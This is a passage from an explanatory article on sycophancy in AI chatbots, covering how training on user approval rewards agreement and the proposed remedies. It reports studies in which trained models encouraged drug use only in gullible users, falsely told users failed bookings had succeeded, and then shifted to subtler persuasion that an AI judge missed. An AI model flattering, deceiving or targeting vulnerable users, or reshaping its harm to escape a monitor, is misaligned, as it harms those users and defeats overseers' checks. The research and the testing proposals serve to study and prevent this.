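The overall preference for agreement is weak and partly justified, since a model should agree with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation is too simple. But the last row shows an important exception. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, the preference for agreement was strongest on claims such as a user's belief that he was right to shout at his neighbor. This fits the experiments on interpersonal conflicts. An average over all topics would hide this exception, because most conversations are about something else.

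The same paper tested two other possible causes. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model with an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 desirable values, such as supportiveness, that they expected to encourage agreement, and gave the judge written criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony, for example, rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to suppress them. With 20 values picked at random, the effects went in both directions. A publisher's principle such as "be kind to readers" can turn into a reward for agreeing with them.

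In the other experiment, 14 finished models received a short profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. This supports OpenAI's observation about memory and means a model can become more sycophantic after release without further training.

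Neither paper shows what happens when a developer trains a model on the preferences measured in that paper. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices but didn't train a model on them. The most direct test is to train the same model with and without a reward for user approval.

### Training on hearts

Meta ran such a test in 2025, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Users of its chatbot could mark a reply with a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get one, then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight of this reward. All three also had rewards for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

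| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often used a heart to end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had received twice as many hearts as the average reply. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye even when the user wasn't leaving. In one conversation, it answered several gibberish messages in a row with farewells. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

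The side effects were much larger than the gain. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart to begin with, so a 28% increase means about 280 more hearts per million messages. The number of messages containing "bye" rose by about 20,800 per million.

The replies also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a pleasing but harmful reply about a quarrel would be well received. The study didn't establish that the chatbot flattered people more or told them more falsehoods. But Han and colleagues found that the reward for hearts was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals, so it offered little protection against flattery or falsehoods.

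### Different treatment for a few users

Training on user approval can also reward a model for treating some people worse than others. In an early demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models in four settings on thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, users asked a chatbot for something like therapy, and some gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged harmful behavior such as drug use. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds of training, the models were encouraging the drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded.

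The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible to harmful encouragement. Background information about these users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% sensible advice.

Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval from 30% to 90% among the susceptible 2% of users and lowers it from 80% to 20% among everyone else. Encouraging everyone would lower overall approval by 57.6 percentage points, while encouraging only the susceptible users would raise it by 1.2 points. Training for approval therefore favors encouraging only the susceptible users, if the training method can tell them apart from everyone else.

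The harm would be hard to detect from average scores. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity gave the trained therapy model the same scores as the original, because their prompts didn't contain the cues that triggered the bad advice. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on such tests but barely reduced the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

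The users were simulated, and real people might not have rewarded the same replies. Most were played by a model as small and old as the ones being trained. Williams and colleagues argue that the result would hold even if only a small minority of real users rewarded harmful replies. The publisher should therefore test the news agent with many kinds of reader, including some who sound lonely, angry or easily led, before training it on readers' votes.

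### Asking for ratings later

If people like flattery at first and regret it later, a developer could wait before asking for a rating. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but its statement included no results.

The choice of delayed measure is crucial because even an obvious one, whether users come back, can reward sycophancy. In the experiments on conflicts, people were about 13% more inclined to return to the agreeable adviser. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a reward partly because they correlated with users staying active in their second week. A model trained to bring people back could therefore become just as sycophantic as one trained on thumbs ratings. Meta's team also warns that long-term signals such as return visits can be much harder to predict from a single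 reply.

A better delayed question would be about the outcome. A week after the conversation, the news site could ask the reader whether he had spoken to his neighbor and whether the advice had helped. His answers would reveal advice that he could see had failed, but not cases in which he was still angry, sure that he was right and grateful to the agent for saying so. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, simulated users gave some ratings after acting on the advice, but they had enjoyed the harmful act, so they still rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. None of these studies tested whether a delay reduces sycophancy, so a publisher should test delayed questions on a small scale before training on the answers.

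### Asking someone other than the user

Outsiders have less reason to enjoy the flattery. Users of the Reddit forum judged 2,000 people to be in the wrong, but the models excused them about half the time. The preference collections suggest a similar pattern. On invalid claims about morals and relationships, Chatbot Arena's users strongly favored agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favored disagreement. Community Alignment recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values, so they may have judged the answers more like outsiders. But the two collections also contain different conversations and answers, which could explain some of the gap.

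The instructions given to outside raters also matter. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, the researchers asked participants to put themselves in the poster's place. These participants rated the agreeable replies higher, by an even larger margin than people with real conflicts did. A developer who tells paid raters to judge an answer as if they had asked the question may therefore get ratings with the same bias as users' own.

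The news agent's publisher could tell raters to consider everyone the reply affects. It could also show half of them the conflict from the neighbor's point of view. If the agent's reply looks fair only to raters who saw the reader's version, the reply probably favors the reader. The publisher would need readers' consent to show their conversations to strangers, or it could use invented conflicts.

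An AI model can do some of this work, with mixed results. Williams and colleagues used one as an outside judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the harm changed form. The chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began to talk users out of traveling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. The judge had more trouble detecting this kind of harm, and a person who read only one conversation might too.

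### Testing for sycophancy without blocking corrections

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. One test won't be enough, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. The final version of SmolLM3 gave up 42.6% of its correct answers under pressure but sided with users' opinions 91.7% of the time. One of the tests Yang and colleagues used describes the same conflict from each side in turn and checks whether the model tells both people they did nothing wrong. This exposes sycophancy without anyone deciding who was right.

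A model can also pass a sycophancy test by becoming stubborn. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how models responded to two kinds of challenge. When the model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, and a good model should have kept its answer. When the model had answered incorrectly, the user supplied evidence for the right answer, and a good model should have switched to it.

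The researchers trained four small models to resist pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, one version of Llama gave up its correct answers 33 percentage points less often. But it also accepted valid evidence less often, by 54 points when the evidence came as a reference note and by 49 points when it came as the user's own claim. The same model improved on both measures on questions about obscure people and things, so the loss wasn't inevitable. Training models both to resist pressure and to accept valid evidence helped, but it failed to improve both in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

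*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a similar problem in more advanced models. It tested instructions that warned a model only about deferring to the user. These warnings also made the model less likely to accept a position from a source described as reliable, and the two effects had a correlation of 0.87.

Whether training against sycophancy does more good than harm depends on how often users are right. Suppose readers challenge 1,000 of the news agent's statements. Before the training, the agent gives up 30% of its correct statements and accepts 80% of valid corrections. Afterward, it gives up only 5% of its correct statements but accepts only 30% of valid corrections.

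| Valid challenges out of 1,000 | Wrong statements before | Wrong statements after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 | 115 |
| 333 | 267 | 267 |
| 500 | 250 | 375 |

If only 100 of the challenges are valid, the training removes most of the errors. If half are valid, it adds 125 errors, which could include the false report that a court convicted the restaurant owner. The training breaks even when one challenge in three is valid. A publisher that doesn't know how many of its readers' challenges are valid can't tell whether the training helped.

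The trade-off may also depend on how much a model can reason before it replies. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also suppresses self-correction. With enough room to reason, suppressing one no longer has to suppress the other, and challenges produce more self-correction than sycophancy. The paper recommends that tests allow full replies and report the rates of both. The news agent can also open the article or the court's ruling to check the reader's objection before it answers.

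### Letting experts stop a launch

Tests cover only problems that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with GPT-4o before the company had a launch test for the problem, and OpenAI has since promised to let testers' judgments block a release even when user trials look good. It also said that problems such as deception, unreliability and personality could block a launch, and that it might let volunteers try some updates early.

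The main evidence for an expert veto is one episode in which the testers who felt uneasy were right. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had disliked an update that turned out to be harmless. A veto could also let testers block updates over matters of taste, since much of their concern about GPT-4o was about style.

Temporarily holding a release would reduce these risks. Testers who feel that something is wrong with a model would save the conversations that bothered them, and independent raters would compare the old and new versions on similar prompts. The hold would last until the results were available. GPT-4o had five major updates in roughly its first year, so even holding every one for a week would have delayed releases by only five weeks in total.

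The news site could give two editors a day to test each new version of the agent. They would try quarrels, weak arguments and false corrections, and describe some of the quarrels from both sides. If either editor asked to delay the release, high reader ratings shouldn't be enough to overrule that editor, because readers may be rewarding the behavior that caused the concern.
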